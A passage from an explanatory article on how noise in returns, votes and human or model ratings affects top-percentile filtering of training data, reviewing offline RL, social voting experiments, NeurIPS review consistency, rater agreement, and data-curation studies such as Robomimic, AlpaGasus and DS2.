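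The success of the top 10 percent on D4RL is therefore poor evidence that the same filter would suit card games, financial trading or answers ranked by upvotes. Researchers could test the model's prediction by adding random noise to the returns of a mixed collection before ranking the episodes, while leaving the episodes unchanged. If the noise had three times the variance of skill, reliability would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.25, and the best fraction to keep should rise. None of the sweeps described here included such a test.

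### Choosing the percentile is also a selection

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that finding the best percentile requires running each clone in the task and comparing the results. They therefore didn't consider percentile cloning a realistic method for learning from recordings alone. For example, a laboratory that can't safely test a robot or a medical policy can't make this comparison.

When testing is possible, the winner's curse applies again, because the reported result is the highest of several noisy averages. If four percentiles are equally good and the errors in their averages are independent and normal, the highest average is expected to overstate the true performance by about 1.03 standard errors. In Breakout, a standard deviation of 61.7 over three runs gives a standard error of about 36, so the best score from four equally good settings with that much variation would be about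 37 points too high.

On the continuous-control data, choosing the best percentile for each of the eight datasets raises the average score to only 57.9, compared with 56.7 when using 10 percent throughout, and part of that gain is probably luck. On Atari, however, using 10 percent because it worked on the continuous-control data would have lost most of the achievable score in Breakout and nearly all of it in Pong.

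Later experiments chose the percentile in different ways. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried 2 and 10 percent and reported the better result for each task. Omori and colleagues fixed the fraction at 10 percent for all the walking robots, which avoids selecting the better result for each robot but doesn't show whether 5 or 25 percent would have worked better. For the Robomimic tasks, they reported the best success rate reached at any point in training, which also tends to overestimate the true success rate because it is the highest of several test results.

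The best filtering threshold can outperform the others by only a small margin. *Filter, Then Reweight* (2026) tested several thresholds in distillation, where a smaller language model learns from a larger "teacher" model. The filter discards the answers to which the teacher assigns the lowest probability, so it selects for agreement with the teacher rather than success. The average result on eight mathematics benchmarks was 58.5 percent after discarding the lowest 10 percent of answers, 60.8 after 20 percent, 58.8 after 30 percent and 58.1 after 40 percent.

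The paper recommends discarding 20 percent. This setting did best on seven of the eight benchmarks, which is some evidence for it, but the results have no error bars and the comparison has no unfiltered baseline. Several of the benchmarks are also small. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination has 30 problems, and the model answered each one eight times. The difference between discarding 10 and 20 percent was 2.9 points, or 7 answers out of 240.

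More testing doesn't always improve the choice at first. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) trained policies with ReBRAC, a method that estimates the value of actions, and repeatedly simulated a selection algorithm choosing among eight of them by running one episode at a time. On one Hopper dataset, the average quality of the chosen policy temporarily fell as the algorithm tested more candidates. This happened because some "distractor policies" had lower averages than the best policies but higher maximum scores, so each one tested could be chosen after a single lucky episode.

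A percentile sweep could have the same problem in a game of chance. In the earlier video game with the safe route and the gamble, keeping the top 60 percent produces a clone that usually takes the safe route and averages 9.3 points, while a strict filter produces a clone that gambles and averages 6. Suppose the laboratory tests each clone in one game and picks the highest scorer. If it tries one strict filter, the gambling clone has a 20 percent chance of scoring 30. If it tries four, the chance that at least one gambling clone scores 30 rises to 59 percent, and when that happens the laboratory will usually choose the wrong filter.

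## How noisy are human ratings and upvotes?

In most of the percentile experiments, a simulator calculated the returns from fixed rules. No such rules exist for written answers or forum posts, so a laboratory that wants the best ones has to rank them by votes or ratings. Researchers can get some idea of how reliable these scores are by planting random votes or asking a second group of people to judge the same work.

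### One random vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with an extra up-vote, an extra down-vote or neither. Because the assignment was random, differences in later votes between the groups could not come from the quality of the comments.

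The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32 percent more likely to vote it up, and its final rating was 25 percent higher on average. According to MIT News, it was also 30 percent more likely to end up with a very high rating. Suppose that half of a set of equally good comments happen to get an upvote from their first voter. They would make up about 57 percent of the comments with very high ratings (1.3/2.3). One lucky vote therefore has a noticeable but modest effect on which comments pass a filter for high scores.

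Planted down-votes had no lasting effect on average. Some readers followed them, but others voted the comment back up, and Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions canceled out. The planted votes also drew more voters of every kind, so part of the effect came from higher turnout and part from changed opinions. Herding after an up-vote appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

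The result varies from site to site. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, planted votes on Reddit posts. An up-vote raised the final score by 11 percent on average and the chance of reaching 2,000 points by 25 percent, while a down-vote lowered the final score by 5 percent. In a later experiment, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), an up-vote again helped posts but had no significant effect on comments, and a down-vote hurt both.

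### Parallel music markets

Planting a vote shows that early luck matters, but not how much the same item's popularity could differ if its history were repeated. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, with 14,341 participants who could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without seeing other people's choices. The rest were divided among eight "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started from the same point and developed separately. The researchers used a song's popularity among the uninformed participants as the measure of its quality.

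Better songs did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts, quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *its complicated*, mentions a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another. The worlds differed more when the researchers listed songs in order of downloads instead of randomly.

The best songs' share of all downloads varied more than that of any other songs, but their rank varied less than that of middling songs. A percentile filter uses only ranks, so it would have kept the very best songs fairly consistently and filled the rest of its top group much more by luck. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real, though the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

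### Quality and popularity on real sites

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, found a natural experiment on Hacker News, a site for technology links that shows 30 articles per page. He compared articles that entered the main ranking within half an hour of submission and had exactly three votes when they entered. Whether such an article started on the first or second page depended on how popular the other articles happened to be at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

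Stoddard then estimated quality, which he defined as the votes an article would get if every article had the same number of viewers and nobody saw the scores. He modeled the votes an article receives in each ten-minute interval as a function of its quality, position on the page, age and current score. When he applied the model to the music-market data, it predicted downloads in the uninformed group well, apart from a constant factor.

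The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News, between 0.54 and 0.75 in five Reddit communities, and 0.57 in the music market. Squaring the Hacker News and Reddit figures gives very rough reliabilities of 0.64 for Hacker News and 0.29 to 0.56 for Reddit.

The true reliabilities are probably lower. Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that made up the scores, so chance variation in the votes affected both. His data also left out articles that hardly anyone saw. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. A good article among the other 3,500 would count as a failure in a collection of all submissions.

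Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech studied popular image links on Reddit and found that 52 percent had attracted little interest when a different user posted them earlier. These reposts act as a second measurement of the same content, and the two results differed widely. However, the later post may have had a better title or appeared in a more suitable community, which is partly skill. Reddit's general manager also told Nieman Lab, in *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013), "The truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem." Gilbert started from links that eventually succeeded, so his figure doesn't show how many good ones never did. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, counted all posts from August 2014 and found that about 52 percent gained no net votes, but these included posts that readers saw and disliked.

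### Two committees for the same paper

The most direct test of percentile selection by raters took place at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that accepts roughly the top quarter of submitted papers. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers sent a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees.

The first experiment covered 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 882 papers, in which the second committee rejected 50.6 percent of the papers that the first accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated what would have happened at other acceptance rates, using the chairs' notes on borderline papers and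 the selection of the best papers for talks and "spotlights".

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% (talks and spotlights) | 88.8% | 96.9% |

Two noisy committees disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the correct decision. In 2021, the two committees' final average scores had a correlation of 0.586, which estimates the reliability of one committee's average. If quality and noise are normally distributed, two committees with this correlation that each accept 22.7 percent of papers will reject about 49 percent of each other's choices, very close to the observed figure. But about 37 percent of each committee's choices will fall outside the true top 22.7 percent, as an unlimited number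 of reviewers would judge it. A second committee's rejection is therefore weaker evidence against a paper than it may seem.

In the normal model, raising the threshold raises the average quality of the selected papers, but a smaller share of them would pass a second time. The increase in disagreement down the table therefore doesn't mean that stricter selection picked worse papers.

At the top, though, the committees agreed less than their scores imply. With a correlation of 0.586, one committee would be expected not to accept about 25 percent of the papers that the other placed in the top 3.1 percent. The actual share was 48 percent (26 of 54 choices). Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the committees also considered broad interest when choosing talks and spotlights, which may be more subjective than a score. A laboratory that adds a vague criterion for choosing its best demonstrations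 could lose reliability in the same way.

Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they removed leniency, the reviewer's own opinion accounted for half of the variance in a single score. They concluded that the two committees' average scores should correlate at about 0.50, close to the 0.55 they observed.

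That comparison doesn't account for the averaging of several reviews. Each committee had at least three reviewers, and if their errors were independent, averaging three reviews would raise reliability from 0.50 to 0.75 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The observed 0.55 is three standard errors lower and, by the same formula, implies a reliability of only about 0.29 for a single review. Reviewers on the same committee may have shared errors, perhaps because they discussed the paper, and the model would count those errors as quality. In 2021, the correlation between committees was already 0.575 before discussion, so discussion hardly improved reliability.

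Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review score and citations seven years later (0.05, standard error 0.05). They did find a correlation among rejected papers, and concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are a doubtful measure of quality, and a narrower range of scores among accepted papers would weaken the correlation. If the pattern is real, ratings would be more useful for removing the worst demonstrations than for finding the top 10 percent.

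### Raters of language-model answers

People who compare answers from language models agree moderately, about as much as conference reviewers do. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts chose the same report 71.4 percent of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts.

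When raters choose each side equally often, kappa equals the correlation between two raters' votes. One expert's vote therefore has a reliability of about 0.43 as a measure of average expert opinion, and three votes together have a reliability of about 0.69. The paper treats the experts' 71.4 percent agreement rate as a practical ceiling on the accuracy of any model trained on these votes. But if one report in each pair is truly better and experts err independently and equally often, each expert must be right about 83 percent of the time to produce that agreement rate. A model could then, in principle, match about 83 percent of their votes by always picking the better report.

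How much raters agree depends heavily on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinical experts rated 60 emotional-support answers, and their kappa ranged from 0.80 on how well an answer soothed the user to 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's views. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each answer. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the answers, and the average kappa was 0.33.

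Raters don't fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons they had made three days earlier, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Agreement was low when raters had first called an answer "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models using only the "much better" judgments.

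Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings from the same person in existing datasets. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a collection of harm ratings, when the same person rated two wordings of a request, the scores were more than 30 points apart in 17 percent of cases.

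Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such inconsistency shifts scores in one direction, so it doesn't average out. Inconsistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than consistent ones, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. The difference in scores could partly be an effect of the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so consistent raters would tend to have high averages even if all raters made equally large errors.

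### Why extra votes may not help

Averaging removes only errors that differ from vote to vote. Suppose each of *n* votes has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Independent votes would have the same variance if there were only

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

of them. As *n* grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.2, a million votes contain no more information than five independent ones.

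*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often language models acting as raters make the same errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and 100 people had labeled each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent. On a task of choosing the better of two answers, the effective number of votes was 2.0, and the best single model was right 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 92.7 percent for the majority vote.

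Using different kinds of models helps less than one might expect. Kohli found that models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies, and that asking models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still beat each individual judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and even judges that differed only in their random training seed shared errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, so people's errors are less correlated than models' but far from independent.

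Those human labelers worked separately, but voters on a public site are all affected by what happened to the post before they arrived. A post that appears when few people are online, or just below the first page, gets fewer votes because fewer people see it. Later voters can't correct this, because the same accident of timing or placement determines how many of them there will be. Ten times as much traffic would give every post about ten times as many votes, leaving the ratios between them the same. In the music market, more participants would have made each world's ranking more stable without necessarily making the eight rankings more alike.

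### Counts and averages

A post with five votes may have had five viewers or five hundred. Dividing its vote total by its number of viewers would remove the effect of audience size, but most sites don't publish viewer counts.

An average rating, or the share of votes that are positive, doesn't grow with the audience, but it is noisiest when there are few votes. A filter for the highest averages will therefore collect answers that very few people rated, and these can make up most of the top scores. An answer that 60 percent of readers like has a 22 percent chance of a perfect score after three votes, while an answer that 95 percent like has less than a 1 percent chance of one after a hundred votes.

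Herding also affects averages, but they can recover. Suppose exactly half of readers like an answer, and its first vote is positive by chance. Each later reader either votes their own opinion or copies earlier voters, voting positive with probability equal to the current share of positive votes. If readers copy half of the time, the expected positive share is 56 percent after 100 votes and 50.6 percent after 10,000. If they copy 90 percent of the time, it is 83 percent after 100 votes and still 71 percent after 10,000. The effect of the lucky first vote fades as long as some readers vote their own opinion, though perhaps too slowly to help. Vote totals don't tend to recover this way when early votes also affect how many people see the post.

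## Does training on the top-rated human data give a better model?

Training on top-rated human data usually gives a better model than training on the same amount of randomly chosen data, but often not a better one than training on all the data. If the filtered data beat a random subset of the same size, the ratings picked out something useful, and if they also beat the full dataset, the benefit of filtering outweighed the loss of the discarded examples.

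### Upvoted Reddit comments

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write Reddit replies from a dataset of 4 million comments and their vote totals. One version learned from all the comments, another only from those with a positive total, and a third from those that a separate model predicted would have a positive total.

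The researchers also used that separate model to score the results. They had trained it on other Reddit comments to predict whether a comment's vote total would be positive. Each new reply scored 10 if the model predicted a positive total and 0 otherwise, so an average of 4.87 means that it predicted a positive total for 48.7 percent of the replies.

| Training | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|
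| All comments | 4.87 |
| Comments with positive vote totals | 7.06 |
| Comments with predicted positive totals | 7.86 |
| Offline reinforcement learning on actual votes | 9.83 |

This filter kept every comment with a positive total rather than a top percentile, so a comment with a total of 1 passed just as easily as one with a total of 1,000. Snell and colleagues used only the sign of the total because Reddit communities differ greatly in size. They don't report what fraction of comments passed, but it was roughly half if the unfiltered clone reproduced the mix of comments in its training data and the judge was right on average.

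In the third row of the table, the filter and the judge were the same model, so the filter made no errors by the judge's standard. Filtering by actual votes produced 73 percent of the improvement that this filter did. But even with the error-free filter, about one in five of the clone's replies failed, although every comment in its training data had passed. Those failures came from the clone's imperfect learning, so a more accurate filter could not have prevented them.

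The offline method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), trains on all the comments together with their votes. For each possible next word or word fragment, it estimates the expected reward *Q* and compares it with the usual reward *V* at that point in the reply. It then changes the unfiltered clone's probabilities:

new probability ∝ clone's probability × e^(*k*(*Q* − *V*))

A larger *k* gives more weight to high-reward words. Snell and colleagues reported ILQL's best result from six values of *k*, while the filtered clone had only one setting, which gives ILQL a small advantage. A simpler version of the method scored 6.23 on actual votes, lower than the filtered clone, so training on all the scores doesn't guarantee a better result.

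Because the judge was a model of upvotes, these scores can't be used to separate good replies from replies that attract votes. Two other results in the same paper suggest the difference is large. An ILQL model trained only to avoid toxic language scored 9.07 with the upvote judge, more than either clone of upvoted comments. The ILQL model trained on actual votes averaged −5.00 for toxicity, on a scale where 0 means non-toxic, −5 moderately toxic and −10 toxic. The standard error was 0.00, so nearly all its replies must have been moderately toxic. The unfiltered clone was less toxic, averaging −3.51.

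The researchers also asked people to rate the replies for upvotes, but found the ratings unreliable. Many replies were short phrases such as "Thank you", and the raters could not see the conversation or the community. So there is no independent evidence that the clone trained on upvoted comments wrote better replies.

### A filter with added noise

Snell and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of noise in a filter's score, using toxicity ratings from an automatic OpenAI filter. A clone trained only on comments rated non-toxic averaged −0.74 on the toxicity scale, compared with −3.51 for the unfiltered clone. They then changed the rating of every moderately toxic comment to 0 or −10 at random, so about half of these comments passed the filter.

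With the noisy ratings, the filtered clone's average fell to −1.61, while the unfiltered clone's stayed almost the same at −3.48. The noise removed about a third of the filter's benefit. ILQL averaged 0.0 with either set of ratings. It could learn that moderately toxic comments average −5, whereas the filtered clone was trained only on those that happened to get high ratings.

This noise affected only one kind of behavior, so it is more like the gamble in the video game than like ordinary rating errors. The experiment also used only one threshold, so it doesn't show whether the noise would have done more harm under a stricter filter.

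The same paper used percentile filters on two other sets of human data and reported the best of three percentiles for each. One set came from 214,930 games of Wordle, in which players guess a hidden five-letter word and lose a point for each wrong guess. Filtering raised the average score from −2.61 to −2.38, and ILQL reached −2.13. Luck matters in Wordle, since even a poor player sometimes guesses the word early. But the word choices in this data weren't really human, because the players had shared only the colored clues and the researchers filled in words that fitted them.

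In the other set, people asked questions about an image they couldn't see. Filtering made no clear difference to how quickly a model's questions identified the image (−5.07 compared with −5.25, with standard errors of 0.13). The researchers then added a penalty for questions answered "yes" or "no". The original questioners had no reason to avoid such questions, so their conversations varied widely on the new score, and filtering raised the average from −10.85 to −7.48.

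### Ranking the people instead of the recordings

The developers of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, chose human games for training by the players' matchmaking ratings, which depend less on luck than single results do. These ratings are similar to Elo ratings in chess and run from about 0 to 7,000. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which turns the game data into a public benchmark, keeps only games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22 percent.

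According to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the original AlphaStar first learned from 971,000 recordings of players rated above 3,500, then trained further on a smaller set from players rated above 6,200. The second stage improved its results against the game's built-in "elite" opponent by 9 percent. Training on the larger set first partly makes up for the small size of the strictly filtered set, because the network has already learned the basics. But comparing the program before and after the second stage can't show how much of the gain came from the players' skill rather than from the extra training. Measuring that would require giving a second copy the same amount of further training on games by ordinary players.

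Selecting games by who won would be a much noisier way to find skilled play. Matchmaking pairs players with similar ratings, so each has a roughly even chance of winning, and the winner of a single game may have played no better than usual.

Robot data offer a better test of ranking people. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced the Robomimic benchmark in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. It includes recordings from six people who controlled simulated robot arms with their phones. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each supplied 50 recordings for most tasks. The researchers trained policies on the recordings of each skill group, on random subsets with the same mix of operators, and on all 300 recordings.

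The table gives success rates for a network with a short memory of recent movements. The Can task is moving a drink can to a bin, Square is fitting a square nut onto a rod, and Transport is passing a hammer between two arms. The network received either exact object positions or camera images. The best operators supplied 100 recordings each for Can and Square but 50 for Transport, where people worked in pairs.

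| Task and input | Best operators | Random 60 | Random 150 | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, positions | 99.3 | 79.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Can, images | 96.0 | 77.3 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| Square, positions | 66.0 | 32.0 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Square, images | 60.0 | 27.3 | 50.7 | 76.7 |
| Transport, positions | 18.7 | 7.3 | 33.3 | 65.3 |
| Transport, images | 39.3 | 8.0 | 25.3 | 42.0 |

None of the random subsets is exactly the same size as the selected one, but the selected recordings did better even against larger random subsets. In Can and Square, training on 100 recordings from the best operators always gave a better model than training on 150 random ones. In Transport, training on 50 from the best pair gave a much better model than training on 60 random ones. The operators' skill clearly mattered, but training on only the best operators' recordings never gave a better model than training on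 the full collection.

A simpler network without memory benefited more from filtering. In four of the same six cases, it did better when trained on only the best operators' recordings than when trained on all the data. With camera images, for instance, its success rate rose from 85.3 to 96.0 percent in Can and from 18.7 to 32.0 percent in Transport, even though the Transport filter discarded five sixths of the recordings.

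The two networks also responded differently to poor recordings. In Square, with exact positions, adding the inexperienced operators' 100 recordings to the experienced operators' 100 raised the success rate of the network with memory from 66.0 to 73.3 percent, almost as much as adding 100 recordings from adequate operators (74.0). The simpler network's rate fell from 58.7 to 46.7 percent. A network with memory may be able to use recent movements to distinguish styles of control, while one given only the current situation has to blend them. The right fraction of recordings to keep therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on the data.

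### Scoring each robot recording

When nobody knows which operators are skilled, researchers can score each recording instead. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several such scores on the same human recordings from Robomimic. The scores were automatic measures of the movement, such as its duration or smoothness, not human ratings. They used each score to select 25, 50 or 75 percent of the 300 recordings and compared the result with a random subset of the same size. Most of the policies used Diffusion Policy, which starts from random movements and refines them step by step into a plausible action.

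These are the success rates for Square, averaged over three to six training runs:

| Retained fraction | Random subset | Shortest recordings | Smoothest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5 | 63.0 | not tested |
| 50% | 70.7 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
| 75% | 76.3 | 80.4 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 79.7 | 79.7 | 79.7 |

With 50 percent of the data, both scores significantly beat random selection, even after correcting for the study's many comparisons. No score significantly beat the full data at any retained fraction, in this task or in Can. A modest benefit over the full data is still possible. The best result in Square, 82.4 percent with three quarters of the data, came from another measure of movement, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.9 points below the full data to 6.4 points above.

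The strictest filter kept the 75 shortest recordings. Of these, 60 came from the experienced operators and only three from the inexperienced ones, but the policy trained on them did no better than one trained on 75 random recordings. Luck is a possible reason. A recording can be short because the nut happened to start in a convenient position, and a filter for short recordings would then remove examples of difficult starts. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they warn that selecting efficient movements may remove useful variety.

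Selecting for variety can do much more harm. One score favored recordings whose paths added most to the diversity of the collection. Training on the top quarter by this score gave a success rate of 41.7 percent in Square, compared with 59.8 to 62.5 percent for three random subsets. The filter kept 51 recordings from inexperienced operators and two from experienced ones, presumably because clumsy movements differ more from one another than skillful ones do. The mix of operators isn't the whole explanation, because two other filters kept identical numbers of recordings from each skill group, yet their policies succeeded 47.0 and 58.0 percent of the time.

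*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) reports better results with a different diversity measure. Selecting demonstrations by this measure generally beat random selection on Robomimic and occasionally did slightly better than using all the data. The paper still predicts that quality scores will work better than diversity scores when a collection mixes good and bad demonstrations.

The testing method can determine whether filtering appears to help. Xu and colleagues first tested each policy at many points during training, with 50 attempts each time, and reported its highest success rate. By this measure, keeping the shortest 75 percent of recordings raised the success rate in Square from 76.7 to 86.7 percent. They then tested only the final version from the same training runs, with 200 attempts. The filtered policies succeeded 79.5 percent of the time, compared with 80.5 percent for policies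 trained on the full data. The second test also used different random starting positions, so taking the maximum may not explain the whole reversal. Mandlekar and colleagues also reported maximum success rates, which makes their smaller differences doubtful.

Some tests on physical robots have been more favorable to filtering. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) scores recordings by how strongly the situations and actions in them are related. On a Franka robot arm, training on the top-scoring half beat training on a random half in every task, but training on all the data worked slightly better than training on the top half for putting a pen in a cup.

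*RoboDrop* (2026) reports a larger gain on four real tasks with 20 attempts each. Policies trained on all the recordings succeeded in 28 of 80 attempts (35 percent). After a filter removed recordings whose effect on the network conflicted with that of clean demonstrations, policies succeeded in 51 of 80 (63.75 percent). This difference is too large to be luck in the attempts alone, although the filter beat the next best one by only four successes. These recordings contained real collection errors, whereas the Robomimic operators had completed the task in every recording. The comparison also assumed that the researchers already knew how many recordings to remove.

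### Answers rated by language models

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to filter Alpaca, a collection of 52,002 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 answers (17.75 percent) rated 4.5 or higher. They then trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the selected answers, on a random subset of the same size, and on all the data.

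GPT-4, a stronger model, compared the models' answers to new instructions and preferred the model trained on the top-rated answers to both of the others. People also preferred it to the model trained on the full data. Three participants judged the larger models' answers to 160 instructions, and by majority vote the filtered model won 63 times, lost 33 and tied 64.

Benchmarks with fixed correct answers show much smaller differences. Each cell gives the score of the smaller model, then that of the larger one.

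| Benchmark | Random 9,229 | Top-rated 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.89 / 38.60 | 33.76 / 38.92 | 33.01 / 38.67 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.88 / 33.40 | 26.03 / 34.4 | 25.87 / 33.84 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 / 15.24 | 12.20 / 15.86 | 11.69 / 15.74 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 / 44.98 | 38.78 / 46.12 | 40.86 / 47.89 |

Models trained on the top-rated answers beat those trained on the random subset in all eight comparisons, which is good evidence that the ratings carried some information. But some margins are tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a 0.61-point lead there amounts to one problem. Compared with training on the full data, the filtered models scored less than one point higher on three benchmarks and about two points lower on MMLU.

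The advantage may be larger in GPT-4's judgments partly because GPT-4 and ChatGPT share some preferences. For example, if both rate long answers higher, the filter will select for length and GPT-4 will then give higher ratings for it. Human judges may do the same. Comparing the filtered model with one trained on an equal number of the longest answers, chosen without ratings, would show how much of the gain could come from length alone.

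Chen, Li and colleagues tried one looser threshold, keeping answers rated 4 or higher. This left about 39,000 answers, or 75 percent of the data, and the model trained on them was about as good as the one trained on everything. They also trained models on random samples of 3,000 and 6,000 answers from the top-rated set. Both did worse than the model trained on all 9,229 top-rated answers, so the amount of data still mattered when quality was held constant.

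The same method worked on human-written data. Dolly is a collection of 15,000 instructions and answers that more than 5,000 contributors wrote for a project of the software company Databricks. The filter kept 2,996 of them, about 20 percent, and GPT-4 rated the resulting model above one trained on the whole collection. The larger model trained on the filtered data also scored higher on all four benchmarks than models trained on the full data or on a random subset of equal size.

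### Correcting the ratings

A language model's top ratings can be mostly wrong even when the model rates most answers correctly. Suppose that 10 percent of answers deserve a 5, and the model gives a 5 to 80 percent of those but also to 10 percent of the rest. The top group then contains 8 percent of all answers correctly and 9 percent by mistake, so more than half of its 5s are wrong.

Pang, Wei and colleagues developed DS2, a method to estimate and correct such errors, in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024). They combined five collections, including Alpaca and Dolly, into a pool of 300,000 examples and had language models rate each one from 0 to 5. They describe a rater's errors with a table *T*, where *T*ᵢⱼ is the probability that an example deserving a score of *i* receives a score of *j*. A perfect rater would have *T*ᵢᵢ = 1 for every score.

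Nobody knows the deserved scores, so the researchers estimate *T* from similar examples. They assume that each example deserves the same score as its two nearest neighbors, meaning the two with the most similar numerical representations of their text. The three ratings then serve as repeated measurements of one quality. If *pᵢ* is the share of examples that deserve a score of *i*, and the errors are independent, the probability that three neighbors receive the scores *a*, *b* and *c* is

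Σᵢ *pᵢ* *T*ᵢₐ *T*ᵢᵦ *T*ᵢ𝒸

where the subscripts of *T* are the deserved score and the received score. The method counts how often each combination occurs in the data and finds the values of *p* and *T* that fit the counts.

Bayes' rule then gives the number of wrong ratings at each level. If *N*ⱼ examples received a score of *j*, and *r*ⱼ is their share of the pool, the expected number of mistakes among them is

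*N*ⱼ × (1 − *T*ⱼⱼ*p*ⱼ / *r*ⱼ)

In the example above, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1/0.17, or about 53 percent of the answers rated 5. DS2 treats as mistakes the ratings that agree least with those of their neighbors, and replaces them with scores based on the neighbors' ratings. Unlike Kelley's correction toward a single mean, this can change the order of the examples and therefore which ones pass.

Pang and colleagues report that a model trained on 10,000 examples chosen by DS2 outperformed one trained on the full pool of 300,000. This doesn't show how much the corrected ratings contributed, because DS2 also selects for examples that are unlike the others. A fair test of the correction would compare corrected ratings with raw ones and keep everything else the same.

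The method also assumes that neighbors deserve equal scores, but a right answer and a wrong one can be close neighbors if they differ by a single word. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such cases to matter little, since their ratings also cover qualities other than correctness and the estimates average over the whole pool. Shared errors are a more serious problem. If a rater scores a whole group of similar long answers too high, the neighbors' ratings all agree, and the correction doesn't remove the error.

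## Why can stricter quality filtering of web text hurt a language model?

Stricter filtering can hurt a language model by favoring pages that resemble a chosen reference collection over more useful pages, or by leaving so little text that training has to repeat it many times. Both can happen in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is too large for people to rate, so laboratories rate it automatically.

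### From Reddit votes to a classifier

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI filter based on Reddit votes. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, which consists of millions of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each link needed at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of net votes. The paper, as quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*, used karma as an indicator of whether other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", so a funny page could pass as easily as an educational one.

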